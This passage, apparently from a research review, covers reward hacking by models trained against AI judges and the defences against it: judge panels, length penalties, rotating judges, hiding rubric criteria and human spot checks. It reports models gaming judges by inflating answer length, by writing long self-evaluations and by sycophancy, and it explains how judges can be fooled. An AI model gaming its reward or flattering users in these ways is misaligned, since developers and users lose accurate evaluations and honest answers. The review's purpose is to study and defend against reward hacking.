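The other change was to ignore any answer on which the judges' ratings differed by more than 1.2 points. With both changes, a panel of DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini produced a score of 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

GPT-4o-mini also marked this test, although a judge from another company ranked the same model first. On a science test with known answers, the panel led by only 0.412 to 0.406, which could be chance. The method also seems to need careful tuning. In an earlier trial with the other pair of judges, moving the cut-off slightly in either direction lowered the score by 3 to 6 points, more than the gain on HealthBench.

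The panel does little about biases that its judges share, even when the judges come from different companies. If both judges overrate an answer, they agree, so the answer stays in the training data. The researchers acknowledge that ignoring disagreements can also discard a correct warning from one judge.

A direct penalty may be a simpler fix for a known bias than a panel of judges. Training with single judges roughly doubled or tripled the length of the model's answers. Adding a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge reduced the average from 3,869 characters to 1,815, close to the untrained model's 1,610. The score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314, on a version of the test that cut long answers short.

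### Changing the judge during training

A judge that keeps changing might be harder for a policy to exploit. No one appears to have published an experiment that rotates several fallible AI judges during training. The closest test, by Egashira and colleagues, relied on a perfect checker, which no developer has for open-ended work.

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose a panel from ten judges separately for each answer, using features such as word count and readability to predict which judges would agree with human experts. These panels matched the experts better than single judges or fixed panels did, but they were tested only for evaluation. If simple features can predict when a judge is reliable, they may also help a policy learn when the judge is likely to be wrong.

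Developers can also keep updating the scorer on the policy's latest answers. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of models that operate computer screens, describes a system that does this. The survey still calls it an open challenge to keep judges reliable under sustained training.

### Hiding the rubric

A policy can infer a fixed rubric from its scores even if the developer hides the wording, but the developer can vary which criteria count during training. *Rubric Dropout* tested this by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. The reasoning was that a generic criterion such as "well-organized" appears in many rubrics, so a policy that finds a shortcut for meeting it can use that shortcut on almost every prompt. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the gold standard.

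Late in training, hiding half the criteria raised an 8-billion-parameter model's gold-standard score from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Hiding criteria slowed the reward hacking but did not stop it. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when every criterion counted. Each setting had only one run.

The mathematics suggests why the effect is limited. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $\delta_k$ be how much better an answer does on it than the other answers to the same prompt. If each criterion is hidden independently with probability $f$, the answer's total lead $u$ has

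$$\text{mean}(u) = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{variance}(u) = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Hiding criteria at random shrinks every answer's average lead by the same proportion, so the answer that scored highest before still scores highest on average. However, the lead now varies with which criteria are hidden. Suppose ten criteria have a weight of 1 each, and each has an independent 50% chance of being hidden. An answer that leads by 0.5 on one criterion has an average lead of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.25. An answer that leads by 0.05 on all ten has the same average lead, but a standard deviation of only 0.08. Training may therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than tricks that raise the score on one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

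Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Hiding similar criteria together worked better at every model size. But hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result on the medical questions than hiding none.

Developers can also add criteria that penalise a trick, but only after someone has noticed it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* mentions an earlier proposal for such criteria, made after models had learned to fool judges by writing long evaluations of their own work.

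### Human spot checks

People can still check a sample of the answers in a training run, and *PROBE* (2026) shows that even a small check can reveal a judge's errors. *PROBE* trained a model to provoke AI agents into breaking rules, with an AI judge supplying part of the reward. During training, the violations the judge reported for one rule rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed program that checked for the same violation confirmed none of them. When people labelled about 200 cases covering four rules, they disagreed with one another on only one case, while the judge agreed with them about as often as expected by chance.

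The number of checks needed depends on how common the exploit is and how often people recognise it. If a share $p$ of answers contains the exploit and a reviewer recognises it with probability $d$, the chance of finding it at least once in $n$ random checks is

$$1 - (1 - pd)^n$$

A perfect reviewer would have to check about 300 answers for a 95% chance of finding an exploit that appears in 1% of answers, but only 14 if it appears in 20%. Reviewers as easily misled as the worst-affected group in Wen and colleagues' study, who accepted 65% of wrong answers, would have to check about 42 when the exploit appears in 20%.

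Spot checks should therefore work best against exploits that fool AI judges but look strange to people, such as those in Liu and colleagues' study. They work less well against plausible mistakes, unless reviewers have plenty of time or an answer key.

Random checks can also correct an AI judge's overall scores. If a judge rates a random sample 10 points higher than people do, its average for the full set is probably about 10 points too high. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops a more efficient version of this method, in which people label 5% to 15% of the cases. Its estimates remained valid in tests where all the judges failed on the same 8% of cases, because the correction relied on the random human labels, not on agreement among the judges.

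That method measures quality but does not train a policy. No published experiment appears to compare otherwise identical training runs with and without human spot checks, so nobody knows how many checks would prevent exploitation or how often a developer would need to make them. The checks also have to influence decisions, unlike the expert testers' doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.
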